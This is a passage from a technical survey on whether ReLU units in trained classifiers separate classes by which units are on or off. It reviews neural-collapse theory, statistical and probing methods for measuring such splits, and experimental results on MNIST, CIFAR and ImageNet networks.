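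Disjoint units give an exact split if every input in one of the classes turns on at least one unit, because S can then be the set of all units that this class ever turns on. But an exact split doesn't require disjoint units. If the layer outputs (1, 1) for one class and (0, 1) for the other, the first unit separates them, even though both classes turn on the second unit and the angle between the outputs is only 45 degrees.

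The cosine between two classes' ReLU outputs must be exactly zero to show that the classes activate entirely different units. A measured cosine near zero shows only that they put most of their activation on different units. For example, the outputs (1, 0.01) and (0.01, 1) have a cosine of about 0.02, so they are almost at right angles, yet both have the pattern 11 because both units are on in each output.

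### Does training lead to disjoint units?

Work on neural collapse suggests that a pattern of zeros can separate two classes. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied image classifiers trained beyond the point where they made no errors on the training set. In the last layer before the classification, the activations of each class clustered more tightly around their mean. The class means also moved towards a symmetrical arrangement called a simplex equiangular tight frame. In this arrangement, after subtracting the overall mean, the means of C classes have equal lengths and each pair has a cosine of −1/(C − 1). For ten classes, that is about −0.11.

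ReLU outputs are never negative, so the cosine between two class means can be negative only after the average of the means is subtracted. Suppose the C class means are orthogonal and all have length r. After their average is subtracted, each mean has squared length r²(1 − 1/C), and each pair has dot product −r²/C. Dividing the dot product by the squared length gives a cosine of −1/(C − 1).

We cannot tell from centred class means whether two classes use different units, even if the measurements are clean. For example, the class means (1, 0) and (0, 1) use disjoint units, while (2, 1) and (1, 2) share both units. Subtracting each pair's average gives (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5) in both cases.

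In *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Features Model*, Dang, Tran and colleagues (2024) left out the inputs and the earlier layers and let each training example have any non-negative activations. They minimised cross-entropy loss plus penalties on large activations and large classifier weights. They proved that if the layer has at least as many units as there are classes, every optimal solution gives all members of a class the same activations and makes the uncentred class means orthogonal. By the argument above, no unit is then active for more than one class.

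Classes with too few examples get no units. Let N be the number of training examples, K the number of classes, and λ_W and λ_H the strengths of the penalties on the weights and activations. Dang and colleagues show that if a class has no more than

N² · K/(K − 1) · λ_W · λ_H

examples, its mean is the zero vector, so every unit is off for it. If only one class is this small, a probe can still recognise it by its zeros, like the equal inputs in the XOR example. Two such classes are indistinguishable. With 30,000 examples, ten classes and both penalties at 10⁻⁴, which are the settings for one of their networks, the threshold is only 10 examples.

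They also trained several image classifiers on datasets with unequal classes, adding a penalty on the activations to match the model. The uncentred class means approached the predicted orthogonal arrangement. This is good evidence that classes concentrate on different units, but because the match was approximate, it is weaker evidence that the remaining units were exactly zero.

A more serious objection is that the activations in a real network can't take arbitrary values. Similar inputs tend to produce similar activations, whatever their labels. Hong and Ling (2024), in *Beyond Unconstrained Features*, call the assumption of arbitrary non-negative activations a "significant simplification".

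Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025), in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, brought the inputs back into the analysis, but they made the strong assumption that any two inputs from the same class have a positive dot product and any two from different classes have a negative one. They studied a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, no biases and very small starting weights, trained by gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

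With two classes, each hidden unit has a single outgoing weight, and in this setting the sign of that weight never changes. Early in training, the weights stay small but their directions change. A unit with a positive outgoing weight turns towards the positive-class inputs and away from the negative-class inputs that activate it. It ends up either off for every training input, and so permanently dead, or with incoming weights that point approximately along the sum of the positive-class inputs. Units with negative outgoing weights do the same for the negative class.

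It is easy to check why such a unit separates the classes. If w is the sum of the positive-class inputs xᵢ, its pre-activation at an input x is

w · x = Σ xᵢ · x.

By assumption, every term is positive when x is in the positive class and negative when x is in the negative class, so the unit is on for all of one class and off for all of the other. After a finite amount of training, the living units therefore form two groups, one for each class, and the class means are exactly orthogonal. The proof requires at least one suitable starting unit for each class, which random starting weights provide with high probability.

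Once the two groups of units no longer overlap, each group trains only on its own class, and the pattern of zeros identifies the class. In the limit, the activations for all inputs of a class point in the same direction and differ only in length.

For more than two classes, the proof also assumes that every unit starts out fairly well aligned with one class and that the data satisfy a stricter version of the separation condition. Min and colleagues tested the prediction by training a network on images of handwritten zeros, ones and twos, which approximately satisfied the basic assumption after they subtracted the average image. Summarising the trained hidden layer with three directions left a relative error of about 0.2%, compared with about 61% for the raw images. This is consistent with each digit having its own direction, but it doesn't show that the units for the other digits were exactly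 zero.

The XOR data violate the assumption. Centred on their average, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), which have a dot product of −0.5 even though they belong to the same class. In the XOR example, each of these inputs activates a different unit, so their outputs are orthogonal. The class can still be read perfectly from the outputs, even though it hasn't collapsed.

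### Structure inside a class

Neural collapse suggests that after enough training, the last layer keeps nothing about an input except its label. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) tested this in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* using CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. They merged the classes in pairs, so that aeroplanes and dogs, for example, shared a label, and trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on the five merged labels.

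By the usual measures, the activations collapsed into five groups. But within each group, the images still formed two clusters that corresponded to the original classes. Yang and colleagues found these clusters with an algorithm that had no access to the original labels, although they did tell it to look for two in each group. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the clusters from the activations. On new images it identified the ten original classes with over 93% accuracy, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels. (They matched clusters to class names in whichever way scored best, since the clustering itself provides no names.)

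The original classes appeared early in training, before the activations gathered into the five merged groups, and remained visible after 1,000 passes through the data. This is consistent with the collapse measurements. The usual measure compares the spread within classes to the distance between them, so it can be close to zero even when the small remaining spread is highly organised. A linear classifier can use a small difference by giving it a large weight.

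How much structure remains depends on the data and the network. Yang and colleagues also trained on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes are officially grouped into 20 broader categories. The network separated buses, pickup trucks and trains from bicycles and motorcycles, but it mixed bicycles with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters. When they grouped the 100 classes at random, the network kept the classes much further apart, presumably because the classes in a random group are less alike. A third type of network, VGG, showed no trace of the original CIFAR-10 classes within the merged ones, even early in training, and Yang and colleagues could not explain why.

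It is also uncertain how far collapse extends beyond the training data. According to Yang and colleagues, Hui and colleagues concluded in 2022 that it occurs only on the training set, while Galanti and colleagues found in 2021 that it carries over to new examples and even new classes.

The surviving structure could lie in either the pattern of zeros or the magnitudes of the outputs. If aeroplanes gave the output (1, 0) and dogs gave (1, 0.01), the second unit would be on only for dogs. If they gave (1, 1) and (1, 1.01), both units would be on for both classes. The distance is 0.01 in each case, and a linear classifier could separate either pair. Yang and colleagues measured distances and clusters but not which units were on, so their experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. They also proved that a simplified network keeps the clusters within a class apart, but its units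 give negative outputs for negative pre-activations, so the proof doesn't apply to splits made by zeros.

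## How is such a split measured?

To tell whether zeros or magnitudes separate two classes, an experimenter must record which units are on, which Yang and colleagues did not do in their experiment. The experimenter starts with labelled inputs that neither the network nor any probe has trained on, with equal numbers from class A and class B. For each input, the experimenter records every unit's pre-activation zᵢ and output hᵢ, and sets dᵢ = 1 if the unit is on and dᵢ = 0 if it is off.

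The next step is to set aside the units that are dead across the dataset. Units that are on for every input are kept, because their magnitudes may still vary and will matter when the probes are compared later. It is best to check the whole dataset first, because a unit that is rarely on can look dead in a single batch. Monitorch's *Activations*, a guide to a tool for monitoring training, counts a unit as dead if it outputs zero throughout one batch, and its example on handwritten digits uses batches of 256 images. A unit that is on for 1% of images has about an 8% chance of outputting zero throughout a batch of that size.

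### One unit at a time

The firing rate pᵢ(A) is the share of class-A inputs that turn unit i on. *Adjustable Bounded Rectifiers* (2015) arranges these rates in a "firing matrix", with an entry for each class and unit. With two classes, the simplest measure of a split is the firing-rate difference

Δᵢ = pᵢ(A) − pᵢ(B).

It is 1 or −1 for an exact split and 0 if the unit is on equally often for both classes.

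Mutual information measures how much the unit's state reduces uncertainty about the label, in bits. Blot, Robert and colleagues (2018), in *SHADE*, give the general formula, which for a unit's state d and the label Y is

I(d; Y) = H(d) − H(d | Y).

H(d) is the entropy of the state, and H(d | Y) is the entropy that remains, on average, once the label is known. A yes/no variable that is "yes" with probability q has entropy

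H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q),

which is 1 bit at q = 0.5 and 0 when the answer is certain.

Suppose a unit is on for 90% of class A and 20% of class B, and the classes are equally large.

- The unit is on for 55% of all inputs, so H(d) = H(0.55) ≈ 0.993.
- Within the classes, H(0.9) ≈ 0.469 and H(0.2) ≈ 0.722, which average to H(d | Y) ≈ 0.595.
- The mutual information is 0.993 − 0.595 ≈ 0.40 bits.

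The label has an entropy of 1 bit, so the unit's state removes about 40% of the uncertainty. The rule "A if on, B if off" is right 85% of the time.

The two measures can rank units differently. A unit that is on for 70% of class A and never for class B also has a difference of 0.7, and the same rule is again right 85% of the time. But it carries 0.49 bits of information about the class, because whenever it is on, the input belongs to class A.

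Mutual information also depends on how common the classes are. If only 1% of inputs belonged to class A, the unit in the worked example would carry 0.016 bits instead of 0.40, and only about 4% of the inputs that turned it on would be in class A. The firing-rate difference would still be 0.7. Using equal numbers of inputs from each class makes units easy to compare, but it reveals little about what a unit mostly responds to in ordinary data.

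### Several units at once

Measures of single units miss a split that depends on parity. In the earlier two-unit example, if all four patterns are equally common, each unit is on for half of each class, so its firing-rate difference and mutual information are both zero. Replacing d in the formula with the pattern of both units detects the split, giving 1 bit of mutual information.

This works only for small groups of units. Ten units can produce 1,024 patterns, so with a thousand inputs many patterns will occur only once. If every input had a different pattern, the estimated information would be a full bit even for random labels, because each pattern would identify one input and therefore its label. Blot and colleagues point out that entropy estimates from a training batch are very inaccurate because it contains so few samples, and that dividing the samples among many classes makes the estimates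 worse. For larger groups, it is safer to train a classifier on the patterns and test it on new inputs.

One can also ask whether patterns from the same class resemble each other. In this notation, the Hamming distance between two patterns is

Ham(x, x′) = Σ |dᵢ(x) − dᵢ(x′)|.

For one layer, as Chaudhari and Moura (2026), in *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks*, explain, this is the number of unit boundaries that a straight line between the two inputs crosses. Compare the average distance between inputs from different classes with the average distance between inputs from the same class. In the worked example, the unit's state differs for 74% of mixed pairs. It differs for 18% of pairs within class A and 32% within class B, an average of 25%. The gap of 0.49 is the square of the firing-rate difference, and this is true in general. Over a whole layer,

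average distance between classes − average distance within classes = Σ Δᵢ².

The average distances therefore summarise the firing-rate differences and add nothing about how units combine. For parity the gap is zero.

An untrained layer can also show a gap. Chaudhari and Moura show that, in a layer with random weights, the expected share of units whose states differ between two inputs is φ/π, where φ is the angle between the inputs after each has gained a constant coordinate for the bias. If φ is 60 degrees for inputs from different classes, a third of the units are expected to differ before any training. Comparing the trained network with an untrained copy shows how much of the gap training produced.

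The crudest summary of a pattern is the number of units that are off, k(x). To test whether class B turns off more units, draw one input from each class at random and compute

AUC = P(k(x_B) > k(x_A)) + ½ P(k(x_B) = k(x_A)).

AUC stands for "area under the curve". A value of 0.5 means the count doesn't favour either class, and 1 means every class-B input has more off units than every class-A input. With only the unit from the worked example, the AUC is 0.85. If we add a second unit that is on for 20% of class A and 90% of class B, and the two units vary independently within each class, the AUC falls to 0.5 because both classes now have the same distribution of counts. This doesn't rule out a split, since the pattern 10 (first unit on, second off) is still 36 times as common in class A as in class B.

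### Comparing three probes

The decisive test compares three linear probes that use the same training inputs, test inputs and labels. One probe receives only the on/off pattern of the layer's neurons, another receives the layer's outputs, and the third receives its pre-activations.

The pre-activations determine the outputs, and the outputs determine the pattern of zeros. An ideal classifier would therefore do at least as well with the pre-activations as with the outputs, and at least as well with the outputs as with the pattern. This ordering need not hold for linear probes, because a ReLU can make a feature easier or harder to decode linearly.

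| Pattern | Outputs | Pre-activations | Implication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | The states are enough to read the feature, which was already linearly readable before the ReLU |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | The ReLU made the feature linearly readable, as in the XOR example |
| Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | The magnitudes are needed for a linear reading |
| Succeeds | Fails | Either | The pattern contains the feature, but the magnitudes prevent a linear probe from reading it |
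| Fails | Fails | Succeeds | The ReLU removed the linearly readable copy |

The fourth row describes the earlier example, in which one class gave the output (1, 1) and the other gave (2, 0) and (0, 2).

Two of the rows need a further check with a non-linear classifier. When a linear probe fails on the pattern but succeeds on the outputs, the pattern may still contain the feature as parity. The feature lies in the magnitudes alone only if a non-linear classifier also fails on the pattern. When linear probes fail on both the pattern and the outputs, a non-linear classifier on the outputs tests whether another copy of the feature survived the ReLU. For the BlueDot layer, an example of this second case, Perduta reports that linear probes reached an accuracy of 0.981 on the pre-activations of the 53 mostly negative units and 0.445 on all 64 outputs.

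The measurements above all require training a new probe for each kind of input. Jung, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *On-Off Pattern Encoding and Path-Count Encoding as Deep Neural Network Representations*, instead replaced a layer's outputs with rescaled ones and zeros and used the rest of the trained network to classify the result. They note that the accuracy is only a lower bound on the information in the pattern, because the later layers were not retrained on the new inputs.

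*ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) tests whole patterns without a probe. For each handwritten digit, it estimates a set of likely patterns from the mean and covariance of the training images and measures the share of that digit's test patterns that fall in the set. This share rises as the set grows, so a high share is evidence of a split only if few patterns from other digits fall in the same set.

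### Selecting a few units

If a probe on the whole layer succeeds, the next step is to find which units it needs. A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier with at most k non-zero weights. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained such probes for over 100 features in seven language models and varied k to see how few units were enough.

Choosing the units is difficult because even a layer of 64 contains about 621 million sets of seven. The usual shortcut is to score each unit separately, keep the best k and retrain the probe on those. The score can be the difference between the unit's mean outputs for the two classes, its mutual information with the label, or its weight in a probe with an L1 penalty. Gurnee and colleagues also tried retraining the probe repeatedly, each time keeping only the units with the largest weights from the previous round. For small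 k, they used an algorithm that can prove its selection optimal.

A score based on class means can miss a split by zeros. The earlier unit outputs 1 for all of class A, 0 for half of class B and 2 for the other half. Its mean output is the same for both classes, so ranking units by the difference in class means puts it last, although its on/off state carries 0.31 bits about the label. Any score that rates units separately also misses parity, where the label depends on whether an odd or even number of units are on.

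Other units may carry a feature even when a small set is enough to predict it. A sparse probe can leave out a unit that duplicates one already selected without losing accuracy, so finding all the relevant units requires removing the selected ones and repeating the search. A small set's success also doesn't show that zeros separate the examples. Perduta found that seven units were enough to predict "country" with 96.3% accuracy, but with a non-linear probe that also used their magnitudes.

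### Zeros and lucky units

Suppose a unit is never on for class B in the sample. If its true firing rate for class B is p, the chance that it stays off for n independent inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so at 95% confidence, a unit that never fires in 500 inputs could still have a true rate of up to about 0.6%. Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that never occurred in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30 and warns that zero events don't prove a treatment harmless. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* gives a formula for other confidence levels, which puts the bound at about 4.6/n for 99% confidence.

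Rarely active units are the most likely to seem to separate the classes by chance. A unit that is on for 1% of inputs in both classes has a 37% chance of being off for all 100 inputs in a sample from class B. Biologists have the same problem when they look for markers that occur in tumours but not in healthy tissue. In *Normal-Tissue Absence, Rather Than Cross-Patient Prevalence, Limits a Fixed Splice-Junction Panel*, a study of liver cancer, applying the rule left only 8 of 981 candidates with enough evidence that they were absent from healthy tissue.

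The bound also holds only for a unit chosen in advance. Covering 64 units at once raises it to about 7.2/n, or 1.4% for 500 inputs. Inexact splits have the same problem. If 1,000 unrelated units are each on for half of the inputs and vary independently, the largest firing-rate difference with 50 inputs per class will typically be about a third.

A Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of units, which limits the chance of even one false positive. The false discovery rate, which *False discovery rate regression* (2013) describes as dominant in many fields, is more permissive. It limits the expected share of false positives among the units that pass. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) applies the standard Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to groups of neurons. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest, find the largest k for which

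pₖ ≤ kα/m,

where α is the permitted rate, and accept the first k. The paper notes that this relies on independent tests, which is doubtful for units that share a layer.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tests which features of a sparse autoencoder are linked to sentiment. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a larger set of rarely active features. Enkhbayar gives each feature a synthetic "knockoff" that imitates its correlations with the other features but has no link to the sentiment label. A feature passes if its weight in a classifier sufficiently exceeds its knockoff's weight. At a false discovery rate of 0.1, 129 of the 512 most active features passed. Enkhbayar concludes that the rest represent noise or spurious correlations, but failing the test doesn't establish that. The guarantee on the false discovery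 rate also assumes that the features are approximately Gaussian, which is questionable for values that are often zero.

Shuffling labels is simpler and keeps the correlations between units intact. Each shuffle assigns the labels to the inputs at random, every unit's firing-rate difference is recomputed, and the largest is recorded. After a thousand shuffles, a unit is accepted only if its real difference exceeds 95% of these maxima. The same check works for probes. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes for the parity of a sequence reached at least 99.97% accuracy, while the average for probes trained on shuffled labels stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%.

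The shuffle has to respect dependence between inputs, such as neighbouring words in a document, so it is better to shuffle whole documents. *INTENSE* (2026), a method for finding neurons in mice that respond to particular behaviours, deals with a similar problem in recordings over time. To estimate how many false discoveries to expect, it shifts the behaviour in time by 25–75% of the recording's length or pairs one mouse's neurons with another's behaviour. It also requires more than 0.04 bits of excess information, to exclude effects that are statistically significant but tiny.

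Another baseline tests how much a probe can memorise. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word a fixed random label and trained a second probe to predict it. They defined selectivity as the real probe's accuracy minus the control probe's accuracy. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best way to solve the control task is to memorise the word list, so it hardly resembles a real linguistic task. The control is still useful for on/off patterns, because a probe with many units and few training inputs can fit almost any labels.

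### Borrowed splits

A unit can split sentences by one feature only because that feature is correlated with the one it responds to. Suppose 80% of the sentences that mention a country also mention food, compared with 20% of the others, and a unit is on exactly when a sentence mentions food. Its firing-rate difference for "country" is 0.6, and it carries 0.28 bits about it. Shuffling all the labels won't expose the mistake of treating it as a country detector, because the correlation is real.

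The remedy is to hold the other feature fixed. Among sentences that mention food, this unit is always on, whether or not they mention a country, so the difference disappears. Another option is to shuffle the labels only within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict success or failure from a language model's internal states at successive positions in its reasoning. Since success rates vary with position, the control shuffles labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average AUC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, so their predictions relied on more than position.

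Researchers can control only for features they have thought of, so the choice of negative examples matters. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians' names. A unit for politics in general will pass as a unit for politicians' names if the negative examples are other people's names, and so will a unit for people if they are random words. In another case, they found a unit that identified the titles of scientific papers almost perfectly in a probing dataset, but less than half of its activations were on titles and the rest were on section headings.

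### Does the network use the split?

A split that passes these checks may still have no effect on the network's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could decode the count from the parts of the representation that corresponded to the objects, but replacing those parts no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count.

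A probe's weights are also a poor guide to which units matter. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) finds that probes trained without a penalty on large weights could predict their target, but changing the activations along their directions did not affect the network as it should have. Probes with a penalty mostly passed this test when the researchers chose the penalty's strength based on the results of such interventions. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) studies a probe for true and false statements and finds that the features closest to the probe's direction were often not the ones that drove the model's behaviour. Features selected by taking into account how they activated flipped the behaviour nearly three times as often.

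Ablation directly tests whether a network uses a unit, by replacing the unit's value with a constant and measuring how much worse the network performs. Gurnee and colleagues zeroed a single unit that responded to French text. In a model with 70 million parameters, this raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% and barely affected the loss on other text. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, ablating one unit raised the loss on French text by only 0.2%. These models use GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU. The small effect doesn't prove that the larger model ignored the unit, since other units may have supplied the same information.

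The constant used to replace a unit's output matters when testing a split by zeros. If a ReLU unit is on for class A and off for class B, setting it to zero changes nothing on class B, so this ablation tests only whether the network needs the unit's output on class A. Testing whether the zero matters on class B requires turning the unit on there, for example by setting it to its average output on class A. Repeating both interventions with randomly chosen units shows how much damage any change of that size would do.

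A network can also hold a second copy of the feature outside the ablated units or direction. *Refit the Probe* warns of this in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". After an ablation, researchers should therefore train a new probe on the remaining activations, and also a non-linear classifier if the feature might survive in a form that is not linearly separable.

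## Do on/off patterns carry class information in trained networks?

In trained image classifiers, the on/off pattern of a late layer often identifies the class about as well as the network's output does. The pattern is less accurate in early layers and narrow networks, and in one small network the last layer's pattern was only half as accurate as the layer's full outputs.

### Patterns as codes for images

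In *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks* (2015), Srivastava, Masci and colleagues used a layer's on/off pattern as a code for the input. They trained a network with three hidden layers on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. They recorded which of the 1,000 ReLU units in the last hidden layer were on for each of 10,000 test images, and plotted the patterns with t-SNE, a method that places similar items near each other. The patterns formed ten clusters, one per digit. Patterns from the same layer in an untrained network formed no clusters.

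They also classified images by pattern alone. For each test image, they found the training images with the most similar patterns and predicted the digit by a vote among their labels. With patterns from a ReLU network, this method made 158 errors on the 10,000 test images, while the network itself made 161. The pattern therefore contained nearly all the information needed to identify the digit. But a vote among neighbours isn't a linear rule, so this result alone doesn't show that a linear probe could identify the digit from the pattern.

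Most units settled early in training. During the first few passes through the data, a unit switched on or off from one pass to the next for up to 20% of images on average, but that share soon fell below 5%.

The on/off patterns were less accurate on harder images. On ImageNet, Srivastava and colleagues used 4,096-unit patterns from a version of AlexNet, an image network from 2012. The correct label was missing from the five best guesses for 29.2% of images, compared with 19.2% for the network itself. The two results came from different classifiers as well as different inputs, so some of the gap may come from the voting method used with the patterns. The patterns also did fairly well as codes for finding similar images. Their mean average precision over the top five results was 58.3, compared with 61.0 for a method that learned binary codes from the layer's full outputs and from labels showing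 which images shared a class.

Their results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from maxout networks, though they are sometimes relevant to claims about ReLU patterns. In a maxout network, only the largest value in each small group of units passes on, so the pattern records which unit had the largest value, not whether that value was above zero. With the same voting method, the error on CIFAR-10 was 11.4% using the patterns and 9.6% using the layer's outputs. On CIFAR-100, the errors were 43.6% and 37.5%, respectively.

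Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, had already made a cleaner comparison by keeping the type of classifier fixed. They trained linear classifiers on the layers of an ImageNet-trained version of AlexNet to recognise 20 kinds of object in another set of photographs, PASCAL VOC 2007. They did this once with a layer's original outputs and once with every positive output replaced by 1. The scores below are mean average precision, which is 100 when a classifier ranks every image that contains an object above every image that does not.

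| Layer | Share of outputs above zero | Score from outputs | Score from pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 87.5% | 25.1 | 17.7 |
| Convolutional 2 | 44.5% | 45.3 | 43.0 |
| Convolutional 3 | 31.8% | 50.7 | 47.2 |
| Convolutional 4 | 32.0% | 54.5 | 51.5 |
| Convolutional 5 | 27.7% | 65.6 | 60.8 |
| Fully connected 6 | 16.1% | 71.7 | 71.5 |
| Fully connected 7 | 21.6% | 74.1 | 73.7 |

In the two fully connected layers, the loss is about the size of the reported error bars. The convolutional layers lose between 2 and 7 points, and the first loses the most. One reason may be that most of its outputs are above zero, so its patterns are mostly ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because layer 6 is almost as lopsided, with mostly zeros, and loses almost nothing.

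This is good evidence that on/off patterns carry class information, because the network had not trained on the 20 PASCAL labels. It only partly tests generality, since ImageNet contains many of the same kinds of objects.

Class information was also spread over many units. In the last convolutional layer, Agrawal and colleagues ranked 256 filters by their usefulness for each class and counted how many a classifier needed to reach 90% of its full performance. It needed 15 for people, 20 for cats and 100 for cows. These classifiers used activation magnitudes, so the counts for on/off patterns could differ.

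### Each unit as a classifier

Measuring each unit's firing rate for each class can show how a pattern comes to identify a class. In *DNNs as Layers of Cooperating Classifiers*, Davel, Theunissen and colleagues (2020) measured these rates in a fully connected network with ten hidden layers of 100 ReLU units, trained on MNIST.

Most units in the first two layers turned on for several digits, but only for some images of each. In the deeper layers, a unit turned on for nearly all images of a given digit or for none. Such a unit divides the ten digits into two groups, either of which may contain several digits. Since each unit makes a different division, a few units together can identify one digit. Davel and colleagues attribute this to ReLU training, which adjusts each unit's weights using only the inputs that turn the unit on.

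The change from mixed to class-specific units happened over a few layers, although one might have expected it to spread over all ten. To measure it, Davel and colleagues defined layer perplexity, which is roughly the number of different patterns a layer uses for one class. Suppose a class has N inputs, and n of them produce a particular pattern in layer l. The entropy of the patterns for class c is

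H(c, l) = −Σ (n/N) ln(n/N),

where the sum runs over the patterns that occur, and the perplexity is

P(c, l) = e^H(c, l).

For a class of 1,000 images:

- If every image has the same pattern, the perplexity is 1.
- If every image has its own pattern, it is 1,000.
- If 900 images share one pattern and 100 share another, it is about 1.4.
- If 900 images share one pattern and the other 100 each have their own, it is about 2.2, even though 101 patterns occur.

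The test images came from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures, with about 1,000 images per class in each. In sufficiently wide and deep networks, the average perplexity was close to 1,000 in the first two layers and close to 1 in the last ones. The drop was more gradual for clothing than for digits, and sharper in wider networks. Adding layers had little effect, because the extra layers passed on patterns that were already nearly uniform within each class.

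In networks with only 20 units per layer, the early layers had a lower perplexity than in wider networks, although 20 units can form about a million on/off patterns. These narrow networks also made more errors on the test images.

A class can have a perplexity near 1 even when patterns don't separate the classes. If every unit in a layer were off for every image, each class would have a perplexity of exactly 1. Davel and colleagues tested whether different classes have different patterns by classifying images from the firing rates.

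If pᵢ(c) is unit i's firing rate on the training images of class c, a new image's score for class c is

ln P(c) + Σ ln pᵢ(c) + Σ ln(1 − pᵢ(c)),

where P(c) is the share of all images in class c, the first sum runs over the units that are on and the second over those that are off. The image goes to the class with the highest score. This treats units as independent within each class, which they are not, but the method needs only the firing rates. The score is also a weighted sum of the ones and zeros in the pattern plus a constant. The classifier is therefore linear and would miss a class that depended on parity.

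They compared it with two other classifiers. One used a smoothed histogram of each unit's pre-activations for each class. The other used the firing rates when a unit was off and the histogram when it was on.

In a network with six hidden layers of 100 units, trained on Fashion-MNIST, the classifier that combined both kinds of information was best in the first layer. In the later layers, all three classifiers were about equally accurate, and they matched or slightly exceeded the network itself. The exact pre-activations therefore added almost nothing there to knowing which units were on. This doesn't show that magnitudes alone would have been enough, because a pre-activation also reveals whether the unit is on.

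The three classifiers reached similar accuracies only in networks that were deep and wide enough. In narrow networks, the classifier based on firing rates did much worse than the other two. Early in the first pass through the training data, however, the firing-rate classifier did much better than the one based on pre-activations. That fits the finding of Srivastava and colleagues that units settle early.

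Davel and colleagues left batch normalisation and similar techniques out of their main experiments. Adding batch normalisation or noise generally raised perplexity, so the patterns within a class are probably less uniform in networks that use these common techniques. They also tried sigmoid units, whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and counted a unit as on when its output exceeded 0.5. Classifying by these patterns still worked well, and in the deeper layers it was only slightly less accurate than using the exact values, so class-specific patterns don't depend on exact zeros.

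### Decision trees from patterns

Mouton and Davel (2022), in *Exploring Layerwise Decision Making in DNNs*, repeated part of this work with new networks. The two papers share an author, so this isn't a fully independent replication, but it reports exact counts and uses a different classifier.

They trained networks on 55,000 MNIST images until the networks classified every image correctly. For each layer, they listed the distinct on/off patterns and labelled each one with the digit that produced it most often. They then built a decision tree, which checks whether one unit is on, then another, until it reaches a digit. The results below are averages over three networks with ten hidden layers of 100 units.

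| Hidden layer | Distinct patterns | Questions in the tree | Tree accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54,739 | 4,682 | 89.60% |
| 2 | 52,265 | 1,341 | 95.67% |
| 3 | 26,357 | 184 | 97.47% |
| 4 | 5,236 | 33 | 97.77% |
| 5 | 900 | 14 | 97.85% |
| 6 | 342 | 10 | 97.84% |
| 10 | 196 | 9 | 97.81% |

Networks of this width were 97.8% to 98.2% accurate on the test images, so from the fourth layer on the tree was nearly as accurate as the networks. The tree used nine yes/no questions, the fewest that can separate ten digits, so in the last hidden layer it needed the states of at most nine of the 100 units. In one network's tree, the first question was about a unit that came on only for images of zeros, while other units came on for several digits.

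In the last layer, a few patterns covered most images. When Mouton and Davel kept only the patterns shared by at least 1,000 training images, about 15 were left in that layer, and a tree built from them was still 95.75% accurate. In the first three layers, no pattern was shared by that many images.

The trees for the early layers are harder to interpret. The first-layer tree classified every training image correctly, but almost every image had its own pattern there, so the tree could memorise them. Its 89.60% accuracy on new images is more informative, although training may not account for all of it. Even an untrained first layer gives similar images similar patterns, and Srivastava and colleagues saw some structure in one.

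Images of different digits never shared a pattern in the networks with 100 units per layer, but some did in networks with 20 units per layer. In the fifth layer of one of the 20-unit networks, four images of a five had the same pattern as 3,221 images of a three. Yet this network also classified all its training images correctly. All of its information about an image has to pass through the fifth layer, so the activation magnitudes in that layer must have distinguished these fives from the threes.

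### Replacing the outputs inside the network

Three groups replaced a layer's outputs with just two values to test whether the network's own later layers could use the on/off patterns. A separate classifier that reads the patterns doesn't show this.

Blot and colleagues did so in four networks trained on CIFAR-10, changing one layer at a time and retraining the layers after it. The table gives accuracy on test images.

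| Network | Original | Late layer replaced | Middle layer replaced | First layer replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 64.68% | 64.92% | 62.45% | 61.13% |
| AlexNet type | 83.25% | 82.71% | 82.38% | 82.01% |
| Inception | 91.34% | 91.41% | 90.88% | 90.21% |
| ResNet | 93.24% | 92.67% | 92.09% | 91.99% |

The fully connected network lost 3.6 points when its first layer was limited to two values, and the other three networks never lost more than 1.3. Blot and colleagues set the threshold between the two values at the average positive pre-activation, so units that were weakly on became zero along with those that were off. Their result shows that two levels per unit can be enough, but not that the ReLU's own boundary is the right place to divide them.

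Retraining also lets nearly the whole network adapt to its new input after a change to the first layer. The small loss therefore shows that the class information is still there, but not that the original network relied on it in that form.

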